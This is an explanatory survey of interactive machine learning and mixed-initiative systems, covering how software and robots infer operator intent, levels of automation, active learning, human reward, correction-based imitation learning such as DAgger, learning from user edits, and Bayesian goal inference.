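# Interactive machine learning and mixed-initiative systems: how AI assistance captures and follows the operator's intent

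## What interactive machine learning and mixed-initiative systems are

Interactive machine learning and mixed-initiative systems are two approaches to building software that works alongside a person. In interactive machine learning, a person looks at a model's output, corrects it and sees the updated result within one session. In a mixed-initiative system, the person and the machine can each start an action, ask a question or hand over control. The two approaches developed in different research communities but share a difficulty. The machine should serve the person's goal, but it can infer that goal only from what the person types, clicks or steers.

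Someone might tell an AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands on a computer) to "clean up" a downloads folder. The folder holds old software installers, three drafts of a lease, some bank statements and a few hundred photographs. Cleaning up could mean deleting the installers, sorting everything by year, or deleting the two older drafts of the lease. The person may want only one of these, and may not have thought about the lease at all.

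### Intent, initiative and authority

The operator, or user, is the person who gives the instruction, whose goal the system should serve, and who can take over control. Intent is the outcome the operator wants. Instructions and actions reveal it only in part, so "clean up" leaves it unclear what should happen to the lease.

Initiative concerns who acts first. Eric Horvitz's *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* illustrates this with an automated flight-booking dialogue. The program takes the initiative when it asks for the customer's destination, and the customer takes it by interrupting to add a side trip.

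Control authority is the right to decide whether an action goes ahead and to stop one already under way. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang and Arkin (2015) found no consensus on what "mixed-initiative" means and proposed a strict test, under which initiative is mixed only if each member of the team may seize control from the other. Many robots described as mixed-initiative would have trouble meeting this test because only the human can take over. So would a coding agent that proposes steps and asks questions but cannot lock its operator out. For most purposes the test is probably too strict, because operators tend to want to be the only ones who can seize control. Control authority also includes deciding when automation switches on. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes how designers can leave that decision to the human, to the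 computer, or to both through mutual suggestions and approvals.

An agent can get one of these three things right and still get another wrong. Suppose it correctly infers that the operator wants the old lease drafts gone. The operator may still not have authorized any deletion, perhaps because a flatmate uses the same folder. The agent should then make a permission request, which is for cases where the action is clear but not authorized. If the agent hadn't known which draft was current, it would have needed a clarification request, which asks for a missing or ambiguous fact. Even with the goal known and the deletion authorized, the timing might be wrong because the operator has one of the drafts open. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz lists poor guessing about users' goals and poor timing of action as separate faults of software assistants, and a designer can fix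 each one separately.

### From a geography tutor to software agents

The term "mixed-initiative" comes from work on teaching machines. Jiang and Arkin trace its first known use to Jaime Carbonell in 1970, the year of his MIT thesis, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*. *AI in CAI* (Carbonell, 1970) presented SCHOLAR, a set of programs that taught geography by typed conversation, as a new kind of computer-assisted instruction (CAI).

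SCHOLAR's design let both the program and the student ask questions. Collins (1974), in *Comparison of Two Teaching Strategies in Computer-Assisted Instruction*, explains that SCHOLAR stored its facts in a semantic network, a web of linked concepts, separately from its teaching procedures. One procedure could turn a fact into a question for the student, and another could use the same fact to answer the student's question. Each fact had an importance tag, with 10 for the most important. The program began with the important facts, went deeper while the student answered correctly, and moved on after a mistake.

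In one transcript in Collins's report, SCHOLAR asked for the capital of Chile. The student instead asked for some cities in Chile. The program listed eight, with Santiago first, and pointed out that the student could now answer or ask something else. The student typed "Santiago", and SCHOLAR praised the answer and went on to a more detailed question about the city. Initiative did pass back and forth, but the program's estimate of what the student knew was crude, because it gave full credit for an answer it had just listed.

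Collins also tested whether this helped, in three experiments with eight high-school students each. Every student learned about two South American countries from SCHOLAR's tutorial mode and two from a mode that presented a block of text and then tested them on it. The tutorial mode did significantly better in the first two experiments and better, but not significantly, in the third. Collins attributed most of the advantage to a second, deeper pass over the material, and only a little to letting students ask questions. The samples are tiny, and a geography lesson is an odd test of the benefits of user initiative, since what the student should learn is decided in advance. When the goal is the user's own, as with the folder, the user's questions and interruptions can provide information that the machine can't get any other way.

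By the 1990s the argument had moved to office software and the web, and was now about whether machines should take the initiative at all. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) set out the two positions in a pair of public debates, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Ben Shneiderman had coined "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces where people point at what they want, act in quick, reversible steps and see the result at once. Pattie Maes built software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and interests, run in the background and act without waiting for a command.

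Shneiderman based his case on responsibility, arguing that people who can see the options and predict what the system will do can answer for their decisions. He also thought that designers of agents underrated human vision. On a display of 4,700 juvenile court cases, his team noticed some odd yellow lines and suspected a bug. The lines were drug arrests, all made in one county on one day. It is hard to imagine anyone programming an agent to look for that pattern.

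Maes replied that people were running out of time and attention. The web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, many of its new users had no training, and anyone with too much to do ends up delegating. People would rather not do some jobs, however good the controls are. Maes, for example, would not repair a car engine even with a perfect interface. One of the agents from Maes's laboratory sold second-hand goods in an online marketplace. A user could tell it to offer a CD at $12, accept no less than $9, and resist lowering the price until near the end of two months. That instruction is much better than "clean up" because it states both the goal and the limits of the agent's authority.

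Maes and Shneiderman were closer than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and held that users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", welcoming adaptive algorithms below the surface, as in a car engine, so long as the behaviour the user sees stays predictable. They left open the question of when a program should act first. Horvitz took that up in 1999 with LookOut, an email assistant that offered to schedule meetings and used a rule weighing the probability that the user had a particular goal against the benefits and drawbacks of acting on it. Marti Hearst, introducing a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, suggested that this kind of work might be the missing link between artificial intelligence and interface design, with person and computer each contributing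 what it does best at the most suitable time.

### Training a model while using it

Interactive machine learning started from a complaint about delays in the ordinary way of applying machine learning. According to *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), specialists ordinarily collect data, choose the features and the algorithm, tune the model and assess the result, while the people who will use the model supply data and comments along the way.

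Amershi and colleagues give the example of a team grouping protein structures for biochemists. The team would compute a grouping and bring it to a meeting. The biochemists would object that two particular proteins belonged apart, or that some group was too small, and the team would adjust the parameters and return with another attempt. Tired of this, the team wrote algorithms that let people add such constraints themselves and try many groupings in one sitting. It is much easier to recognize a wrong group than to specify the right grouping in advance, but the old process required another meeting each time the biochemists reviewed a new attempt.

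According to Amershi and colleagues, interactive machine learning differs from other machine learning in that the model updates immediately after the user's input, and each update makes a small change to one aspect of its behaviour. A user can therefore see what a correction did and choose the next one accordingly, without knowing how the algorithm works. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen introduced the term to human-computer interaction research in 2003 with Crayons, a program for training image classifiers with brushstrokes.

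Interactive machine learning changes what the model has learned about the user's wishes, while mixed-initiative design determines who does what next. For example, an agent that remembers a correction and asks before its next deletion needs both.

### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers who work on vehicles and control rooms have their own terms for dividing work between people and machines. The FAA's *Automation* (2003) uses "automation" to mean that a device independently performs a function a human used to carry out. Work can also be partly automated. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, divides the range from no automation to full automation into ten levels.

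At level 1 the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it over for execution. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer carries out its selected action if the human approves. At level 6 it informs the human in time for them to stop the action. At level 7 it does the job and then always reports to the human. At level 8 it reports only when the human asks, and at level 9 only when its own program calls for a report. At level 10 the computer also determines whether to do the job.

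The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of not answering. If an operator is at lunch when the system proposes a deletion, the deletion goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

A single scale is weak because it treats more automation as less human control. Shneiderman's own film browser is a counterexample. Its software filtered and redrew a display of 1,500 films within a tenth of a second of each slider movement, which gave the user more control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed this weakness by separating four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out.

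Experimental evidence supports keeping them apart. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people ran a simulated control task under various levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. Automating the execution of actions helped performance most while everything worked, but people who had been removed from that part of the task recovered worse after a failure. Automating the choice of action lowered workload and improved people's awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when people and software generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

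The table applies the four functions to two familiar systems. The first is a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. The second is a coding agent assigned to fix a bug. It can edit files freely but must ask before publishing anything.

| Function | Driver-assistance system | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors track lane markings and nearby vehicles; the driver watches the road too | The agent reads files and runs tests; the operator supplies the bug report |
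| Analysing it | Software computes lane position and closing speed; the driver judges anything unusual | The agent works out a likely cause; the operator may check it |
| Choosing | Software sets steering and speed; the driver picks the route and the maximum speed | The agent selects a change to the code; the operator decides what counts as fixed |
| Acting | Software steers and brakes; the driver can override it by wheel or pedal | The agent edits files at once, but publishes only after approval |

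Neither system operates at a single level. The coding agent is near level 7 when it edits a file and reports the change, and at level 5 when it waits for approval to publish. The car corrects its steering without asking, because there is hardly time to ask. A driver might need three seconds to read a question and answer it, and at 108 kilometres an hour the car covers 90 metres in that time. Permission requests are a natural safeguard for the coding agent, which can wait hours for an answer, but they are close to useless for steering corrections, so the driver has to stay safe by watching the car and overriding it.

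### The working loop

Systems that follow an operator's intent go through roughly the same cycle, which the downloads folder can illustrate. The operator teaches the agent by moving two bank statements into a subfolder called "2026". (If the agent had picked out those two files and asked where they belonged, that would be active learning, in which the model chooses which examples a person should label.) The agent then infers a goal, assigning more probability to sorting by year and less to deleting everything. These probabilities make up its goal belief, and they depend on a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given goal behaves. The system then decides whether to act on its best guess, ask, or wait for more evidence.

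Then the two act together, with the agent filing statements while the operator deals with the lease. On a robot arm, they can work together much more closely. Under shared autonomy, operator input and machine assistance jointly determine each movement, and a rule called arbitration sets how much weight each command gets. During the work, the system also shows the operator what it has detected, what it has inferred and what it is about to do, which is called transparency. For the folder, a list of planned moves might be enough. The operator monitors the work, but after forty harmless moves in a row, few people read the forty-first request with care. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

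Finally, takeover transfers control from the machine to the person, and either side can start it. For example, the operator notices that the agent has moved a lease draft to the wrong place, stops the agent and puts the file back. The system can then learn from that correction in the next round. If the agent had erased the only copy instead, the operator could still take over but could not restore the draft.

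## Teaching a model through labels, feedback and corrections

Besides dragging two bank statements into a subfolder, people can teach an agent by labeling examples, pressing a key when a robot does something right, or taking the controls when it does something wrong. How well these methods work depends partly on the algorithm and partly on what people are willing and able to do, which designers have often misjudged.

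### Paint, view, correct

Crayons, the image-training program from 2003, is still a very clear example of the interactive cycle. Fails and Olsen, in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, built it for designers who want a camera to follow something, such as a hand. This requires a classifier, here a program that decides whether each pixel shows skin or background. In Fails and Olsen's experience, a manually coded classifier could take weeks or months to get working.

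With Crayons, the designer loads photographs and paints a few strokes of one colour on the hand and a few of another on the background. The program trains a classifier, using every painted pixel as a labelled example, and shows its prediction for all the pixels as a see-through layer over the photograph. The designer looks for mistakes, paints over them and requests a new classifier. In the published example, the first classifier labelled much of the hand as background. After more strokes marking skin, the second got most of the hand right but labelled some of the background as skin, which the designer corrected in the next round.

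Fails and Olsen wanted each new classifier to be ready within one to three seconds, which ruled out neural networks on the computers of the time. They used decision trees instead, which sort examples by a series of thresholds, such as whether a pixel is redder than some value. Each pixel had about 175 features, so to save time the program looked for thresholds only in the middle fifth of each feature's values. This made each classifier learn less well, but designers still got a good one sooner because they could correct its mistakes quickly.

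Five people with brief training tried Crayons on four problems, and each worked until the classifier agreed with a careful hand-labelling on 98% of pixels. Training a classifier to find a laser spot took 39 seconds on average, and training one to find skin took 5 minutes 20 seconds. Nobody took longer than seven minutes. Fails and Olsen estimated that this was at least a thousand times faster than programming the classifiers by hand, but nobody did that for comparison. They also noticed that people finished sooner when they painted a little and then checked the result than when they painted a lot first.

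This helps explain why Amershi and colleagues want updates to be rapid, focused and incremental. If retraining took an hour, everyone would have to paint a lot before checking the result. If a stroke at the edge of the hand also changed how the classifier treated the far wall, the designer would struggle to tell which stroke had caused which error. If one stroke could change the whole result, the designer would have to recheck every photograph after each correction. Updates in Crayons were not fully focused, since fixing the skin spoiled some of the background, but the designer could see the damage within seconds.

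*A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) points out that ordinary training could produce the same classifier if given the same strokes all at once. The advantage of the cycle is that seeing the errors prompts the designer to produce those strokes, just as seeing a wrong grouping prompted the biochemists to object.

### Letting the model choose the examples

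In Crayons the person chooses which examples to label, whereas in active learning the model selects them, often by uncertainty sampling, which picks the example whose label the model is least certain about. For a yes-or-no label, that is the example with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. Suppose an agent estimates the probability that each of three files belongs in the "2026" folder as 0.97, 0.52 and 0.08. It should ask about the second file, because it can already guess the answer for the other two. With more than two possible labels, a common measure of uncertainty is the entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the labels.

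Active learning often reaches a given accuracy with fewer labels. It has worked well for sorting texts and recognizing objects, where developers often pay people to answer questions for long stretches. Teaching a robot face to face is a different situation. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach simple concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot. One concept was "house", a pink triangle on top of a square of any colour. The teacher arranged two paper shapes on a table and told Simon whether they made a house.

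Simon's software chose its questions using a method related to uncertainty sampling. It kept all the rules that best fitted the labels so far and had them vote on possible new arrangements. If eight rules remained and split four to four on an arrangement, either answer would eliminate half. Each person taught Simon in four modes. In one it never asked questions, and in another it asked after every label. In a third it asked only when the teacher's last example had been uninformative or few informative examples were left. In the last it asked only when the teacher invited a question.

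Questions helped Simon learn. When Simon stayed silent, only six of the 24 people taught it the exact concept. All three questioning modes did significantly better, with no significant difference between them. But a question on every turn reduced people's sense of control. Amershi and colleagues report that some participants found the stream of questions annoying, lost track of what they were teaching, or said they would "turn their brain off".

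The same participants preferred all three questioning modes to the silent one, and they rated the mode with constant questions the easiest, in one person's words "because I didn't have to think". Given a choice between the other two questioning modes, two thirds wanted to decide for themselves when Simon could ask. Everyone used the silent mode first, and each mode always came with the same concept, so practice or an easier concept could account for part of the difference.

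Some of Simon's questions were also poor. The robot could ask for only one of the two shapes to change at a time, so it sometimes had to ask about an arrangement it could already classify, and people noticed. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz later distinguished three kinds of question. A label query asks whether an example belongs, a demonstration query asks the person to show what to do, and a feature query asks about a property directly, such as "Does the colour of the bottom piece matter?" The answer to that question could save a teacher from labelling the same house in four colours.

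### Teaching by reward

Labels suit tasks with a single answer, but for a task with many steps, a person may find it easier to watch the program and react. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, study this kind of teaching using their TAMER method. The person presses one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). Because people take time to react, the program spreads each key press over the last few actions. It then fits a model R(s, a), which predicts the reward the person would give for action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

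TAMER looks no further than the next action, so the person has to guide it all the way to the goal. A successor, VI-TAMER, learns the same model of the person's rewards but plans ahead with it. It maximizes the sum

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the predicted reward for the next action, R₁ for the one after, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Planning ahead ought to make teaching easier, since a person could reward the goal and leave the route to the machine. But in tasks that end at the goal, it can produce an agent that never gets there.

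People tend to give more reward than punishment when they train a model. Knox and Stone cite an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which about 70% of the feedback was positive. In two of Knox and Stone's own earlier studies, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these trainers mostly pressed the reward key even though the Tetris programs they were training could not clear ten lines in a game.

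Suppose that a robot can walk in a circle and that the trainer's reactions along the circle average +0.5 a step. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking in that circle forever is worth

0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50.

If the trainer gives +1 for finishing and finishing ends the task, finishing is worth 1. A robot that maximizes this sum will keep circling unless the trainer makes the final reward larger than 50. With a discount factor of 0.7, circling is worth about 1.7, which is still more than finishing. Finishing is worth more only when the discount factor is below 0.5. At 0, which is TAMER's setting, circling is worth 0.5 and finishing is worth 1, so the robot finishes.

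Knox and Stone tested this with 42 online trainers, who taught a simulated robot to reach water in a small maze. They randomly assigned each trainer one of five discount factors from 0 to 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and the difference between 0 and 1 was highly significant (p = 0.0006). About 87% of trainers created at least one circle whose rewards added up to a positive total. But the bias can change, because with discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers ended up giving more punishment than reward, apparently because they saw that reward wasn't working.

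One remedy was to let the task continue after the robot reached the goal. In a second version of the maze, the robot returned to the start after reaching the water and could keep earning reward. Agents that planned far ahead then learned well. Knox and Stone also found evidence that these agents learned where the goal was as well as the steps to it, which helps if something later blocks the usual path. The remedy is incomplete, though, because a program can't recalculate the value of every situation in a large task. When the agents mostly updated situations near their current position, the positive bias caused problems again.

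People also use reward for purposes the algorithm doesn't allow for. Amershi and colleagues describe a baking game in which trainers were instructed that they could not tell the agent which action to take. Many still rewarded an empty bowl to get the agent to pick it up, and the agent learned significantly better after the researchers changed the program to accept such hints. In another study, people could choose how to teach a simulated drone, and nobody taught by feedback alone.

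### Learning from interventions

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, lets people show a machine what to do. The system records a person performing the task and trains a policy (a rule that picks an action for each situation) to predict the person's actions. Problems appear when the policy runs alone. For example, a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane provides no examples of how to get back from the edge. A small steering error then takes the car somewhere the recordings do not cover, which makes another error more likely.

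*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on how much worse than an expert a policy trained to imitate that expert can perform. Suppose the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and the task has T steps, each with a loss of at most 1. The policy's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound contains T² because the policy has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can increase the loss on up to T steps.

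With an error of 0.01 and 100 steps, the upper bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so every step could go wrong. The actual number can be lower. A policy that has a 1% chance of a first error at each step, and gets every step wrong after that, would get about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average, even though it matches the expert 99% of the time before it makes a mistake.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to deal with this. It works as follows:

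1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into, including the bad ones.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the best resulting policy has an excess cost of at most uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with the length of the task. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, an error of ε = 0.01 and T = 100 steps, the bound is 1 plus the constant, instead of 100.

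That comparison assumes that ε can reach 0.01 in DAgger's bound and that u is small. In DAgger's bound, ε measures errors in the situations that the learner's own policies get into, which may be more varied and harder to learn, so reaching 0.01 could take more work. The second assumption holds when mistakes are easy to correct, such as when a car drifts to the edge of a lane. When mistakes are irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, u can grow in proportion to T, and the bound becomes quadratic again.

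Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behaviour cloning can also achieve linear growth if it trains with a logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. The result holds when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and the learner uses one policy for all steps. They found that interaction brings no further gain in general under these conditions.

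Robots often don't meet the requirement that the model be able to represent the expert. A person may act on something that the robot's cameras can't see, and then no amount of data will let the robot match the person exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that errors grew strongly with task length under behaviour cloning and less under DAgger, and suggested that this kind of mismatch is a more basic cause than a shortage of data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that, for continuous movements, errors can compound exponentially regardless of the learning procedure, and therefore looks at changing how the data are collected.

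### Who decides when the person steps in

DAgger's original form is awkward for human experts because they must supply the correct action for every situation while the policy is in control. In human-gated versions such as HG-DAgger, the person watches and takes over when they see fit. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a paper on a clothes-folding robot, describes the usual arrangement. The operator intervenes when the robot gets into an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state, takes full control, and guides it back to a state from which it can continue.

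In robot-gated versions, the software requests help when a measure of its uncertainty or risk crosses a threshold. This is active learning applied to situations instead of examples. Nobody has to watch all the time, so one person might look after several robots. But the software won't request help when its policy is confidently wrong, and if the threshold is low it will interrupt people too often, much as Simon did. Human gating can catch confident mistakes if the person is paying attention and notices them in time.

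### Recent results with robots

Any extra data might improve a robot, so a useful comparison keeps the amount of data constant. *DreamVLA* (2026) did this on four simulated tasks. One policy learned from 800 ordinary successful runs, and another reached the same total through three rounds of DAgger. The first policy succeeded 0%, 54%, 57% and 0% of the time, and the DAgger policy 54%, 60%, 69% and 18%. The benefit was largest on the two tasks where the first policy never succeeded. The expert was another program, which isn't subject to fatigue or inconsistency, so human corrections might help less.

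Experiments with people and physical robots gave similar results. In *Recova* (2026), training on corrections raised the mean success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. In a later 14-minute session with four robot stations running at once, the policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, and human control took up 11% of the stations' combined time. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), two policies trained only on successful demonstrations could not fold a garment, and human corrections improved both substantially. As corrections accumulated, performance levelled off on two of the three tasks but kept improving on the third, plugging in an Ethernet cable.

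*Pixel-UMI* (2026) measured how far a robot got in folding a box and hanging up a jacket. Average progress rose from 6.8% to 50.7% after one round of corrections and to 79.8% after a second. Each round let the robot get further into the task, where it made new mistakes for people to correct. Training on each full corrected run worked better than training only on the parts the person controlled, which reached 69.8%.

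What people do during an intervention probably matters as well. In *RaC* (2025), they first bring the robot back to a familiar state, then show it how to continue. The first step doesn't advance the task, but it teaches the robot how to get into a position to try again. *RoboPrompt* (2026) requires less from people, who steer the robot with occasional guidance. Over successive rounds on three physical tasks, success rose while the amount of steering fell or stayed about the same.

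Retraining a large model on a few corrections can also damage skills it already had. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the model unchanged. Many current robot models turn random noise into movements. When a person corrects the robot, FlowDAgger works backwards to find the noise that would have made the model produce the person's movement, and it trains a small network to supply such noise in similar situations. On twelve simulated tasks, with 50 additional runs each, this raised mean success by 25 percentage points and was the best method on eight of them. Two other methods that used the same kind of corrections gained far less.

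Most of these figures come from a few tasks that the robots' developers chose, and seven or eight episodes is not many. The operators may also have been unusually good at correcting robots. Still, the gains are large and recur across different robots.

### Learning from edits to text

Users of writing assistants constantly make corrections by editing drafts before sending them. For example, a user might delete the second paragraph of a drafted email to a landlord, leave a clumsy sentence in the first, and send it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single edit can serve as three kinds of training signal.

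The system could treat the edited email as the right answer and train the model to produce it, but this would also teach the model the clumsy sentence in it. It could assume only that the edited email is better than the draft, and train the model to prefer it. Or it could count the changes and train the model to write drafts that need fewer of them. Counting is flawed because inserting "not" is a very small change that can reverse the email's meaning.

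The best reading depends on the user, so Misra and colleagues train a separate model for each reading, plus another that combines the first two. During use, the system mostly picks the model whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, and occasionally tries the others in case they do better. In tests on two kinds of writing task, this beat any single reading. However, the users were simulated, so the tests didn't include people who leave clumsy sentences unedited because they are in a hurry.

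In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 medical encounters for which clinicians had edited notes drafted by an AI product. They estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the model's input supported. A doctor might add a test result that came in later, or something a colleague mentioned. Such an edit can be correct and still be bad training data, because the model could only have produced it by making it up.

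Because real edits of this kind are not public, Jeong and colleagues tested the effect on simulated ones. Language models drafted hospital summaries, and another model edited the drafts to bring them closer to summaries that clinicians had written. Training on the raw edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less accurate. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the team removed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the gain in similarity and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten patients, judging how well the records supported them. Compared with the original model's summaries, those from the model trained on raw edits were worse in eight cases, while those from the model trained on filtered edits were as good or better in nine.

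### What a correction leaves ambiguous

The unsupported edits illustrate a general problem. A correction shows what someone changed but not why, and the reason determines how widely the system should apply the change. A clinician who turns a paragraph into bullet points may be expressing a personal habit or following a rule shared by everyone on the ward. Jeong and colleagues had a language model sort edits into personal and general ones, and it agreed with experts only 52% of the time. The experts themselves were unanimous on only 64% of the edits, so better software may not be enough to solve the problem.

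A lack of feedback is also ambiguous. Dudley and Kristensson describe ReGroup, a tool that helps people group their contacts on a social network. When a user picks someone further down the list, ReGroup treats the people above as probable non-members. But the user may not have noticed them, and Dudley and Kristensson warn that leaving an example out doesn't make it a counterexample. Similarly, an operator who lets a robot continue may approve of what it is doing or may be looking at something else. *DeMaVLA* uses the rate of interventions to judge whether a robot needs more teaching, which works only if operators keep the same standards throughout.

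A system can reduce the ambiguity by asking a feature query or by assigning probabilities to several interpretations of a correction. Explaining the model's errors can also help by showing users which corrections would fix them. These methods help little if the user's own idea of the goal is changing, which Dudley and Kristensson note often happens during training.

Training a model can also change what a person wants from it. Wekinator, which Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman described in 2011, lets musicians build instruments that they play by moving. A musician records pairs of gestures and sounds, a neural network learns to fill in the sounds between them, and the musician tests the result by playing it. Amershi and colleagues report that students learned to give clearer examples, and that some changed their goals to fit what the system could learn. A professional cellist who was training it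 to recognize bowing gestures discovered that their own bowing was less precise than they had believed.

For a musician this may be no loss, since finding an unexpected sound is often part of composing. It is more worrying when the task itself matters. Someone who depends on a robotic arm to eat might stop asking for soup because the arm always spills it, and the arm would then record fewer corrections.

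## Inferring a person's goal from what the person does

To help someone eat, a robotic arm has to identify which item on the table the person is steering towards. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, point out that people can't specify some goals precisely, such as how large a bite to cut, and that earlier work suggested collaboration suffers when people have to state their goals. Many systems therefore infer the goal from the person's actions instead of asking.

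### A cup, a bottle and Bayes' rule

The standard method is Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, which is the probability of each goal before the person has done anything. It also needs a likelihood, which is the probability that someone with a given goal would take the action the system has just observed. The system multiplies prior and likelihood for each goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

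P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / Σ P(action | g) × P(g)

The sum runs over every possible goal g. The result is the updated goal belief, which becomes the prior for the next action.

The likelihood comes from the human model. If the human model assumed that people never make mistakes, a single twitch towards a bottle would rule out the cup beside it for good. Designers commonly assume instead that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick good actions, and pick an action less often the more it costs them:

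P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × extra cost)

The extra cost is how much worse the action is than the best one available for that goal, for example in time or distance. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the system still has to rescale the values so that the probabilities of all available actions add up to 1. β describes how reliably the person avoids actions with a high extra cost. At β = 0 the person acts at random, so the system can't infer the goal from the actions. As β grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the best action.

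Suppose an operator is steering an arm towards either a cup or a bottle, and the system starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. A step towards the operator's goal has no extra cost, and a step towards the other object has an extra cost of 1. With β = 1, someone who wants the cup steps towards it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 and towards the bottle with probability 0.27. One step towards the cup therefore raises the cup's probability to 0.73. Each further step towards the cup multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7.

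| What the operator has done | Belief in the cup, β = 1 | Belief in the cup, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the cup | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Two steps towards the cup | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Three steps towards the cup | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| One step towards the bottle | 0.27 | 0.05 |

With β = 3 the system can start helping after one step, but one slip towards the bottle makes it assign a 95% probability to the wrong object. If the operator's real β is 1, the first step will be such a slip more than a quarter of the time. One step towards the cup brings that probability back to 50%, but by then the arm may already be moving towards the bottle. A person with a tremor needs a lower β than a person with steady hands, and may need a lower one still when tired.

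The prior also affects how quickly the system changes its estimate of the goal. Suppose the operator usually wants the cup, so the system starts with a belief of 0.9 in the cup. With β = 1, one step towards the bottle lowers that belief only to 0.77, and the bottle becomes the more likely goal only after three such steps. This strong prior is helpful if the first step was a slip, but annoying if the operator wants something different today.

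Javdani and colleagues apply the rule to the whole sequence of joystick commands sent to a real robot arm. The likelihood of a sequence falls exponentially as its total cost rises. They noticed that people move quickly while far from an object and slow down to line up with it, so they assigned a lower cost to time spent near a target. The calculation can run 50 times a second, but evidence can accumulate slowly. In an experiment where people used the arm to pick up bites of food from a plate, a system that waited for a confident prediction took 29.4 seconds on average to reach one.

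Once a robot arm starts helping, its own movements can distort the system's estimate of the operator's goal. If the system predicts that the operator wants a cup, moves the arm towards it and then counts that movement as the operator's, it will assign a higher and higher probability to that prediction. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by counting only the operator's commands.

Other signals can speed up the inference. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) combines joystick direction with gaze, since people tend to look at the objects they are about to use. It counts gaze only when the eyes move at less than 30 degrees a second for at least a tenth of a second, because people see little during the fast jumps in between. If the two signals are independent given the goal, their likelihoods multiply. For example, a glance that is three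 times as likely if the person wants the cup, combined with one step towards it at β = 1, gives a belief of 0.89 that they want the cup.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft researchers applied the same rule to office software in the 1990s. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype that tracked what people did in Excel and inferred what they needed help with.

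They first tested whether human experts could infer a user's goal. The experts watched the user's screen from another room and typed advice, which the user believed came from an experimental help system. They could often recognize the goal, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes understood it only after a period of confusion. Bad advice could be harmful because users took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and gave more of the same advice. As in the robot arm example, the helper mistook the effects of its own help for evidence of the user's goal.

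The study gave the team a list of useful signals, including searching through several menus, dwelling on an object, pausing suddenly, undoing an action, closing a dialog box without using it, and taking more steps than necessary. Lumière linked such signals to about 40 Excel problems through a Bayesian network, a model in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. The network also accounted for the user's expertise and separately estimated whether the user would welcome help at that moment.

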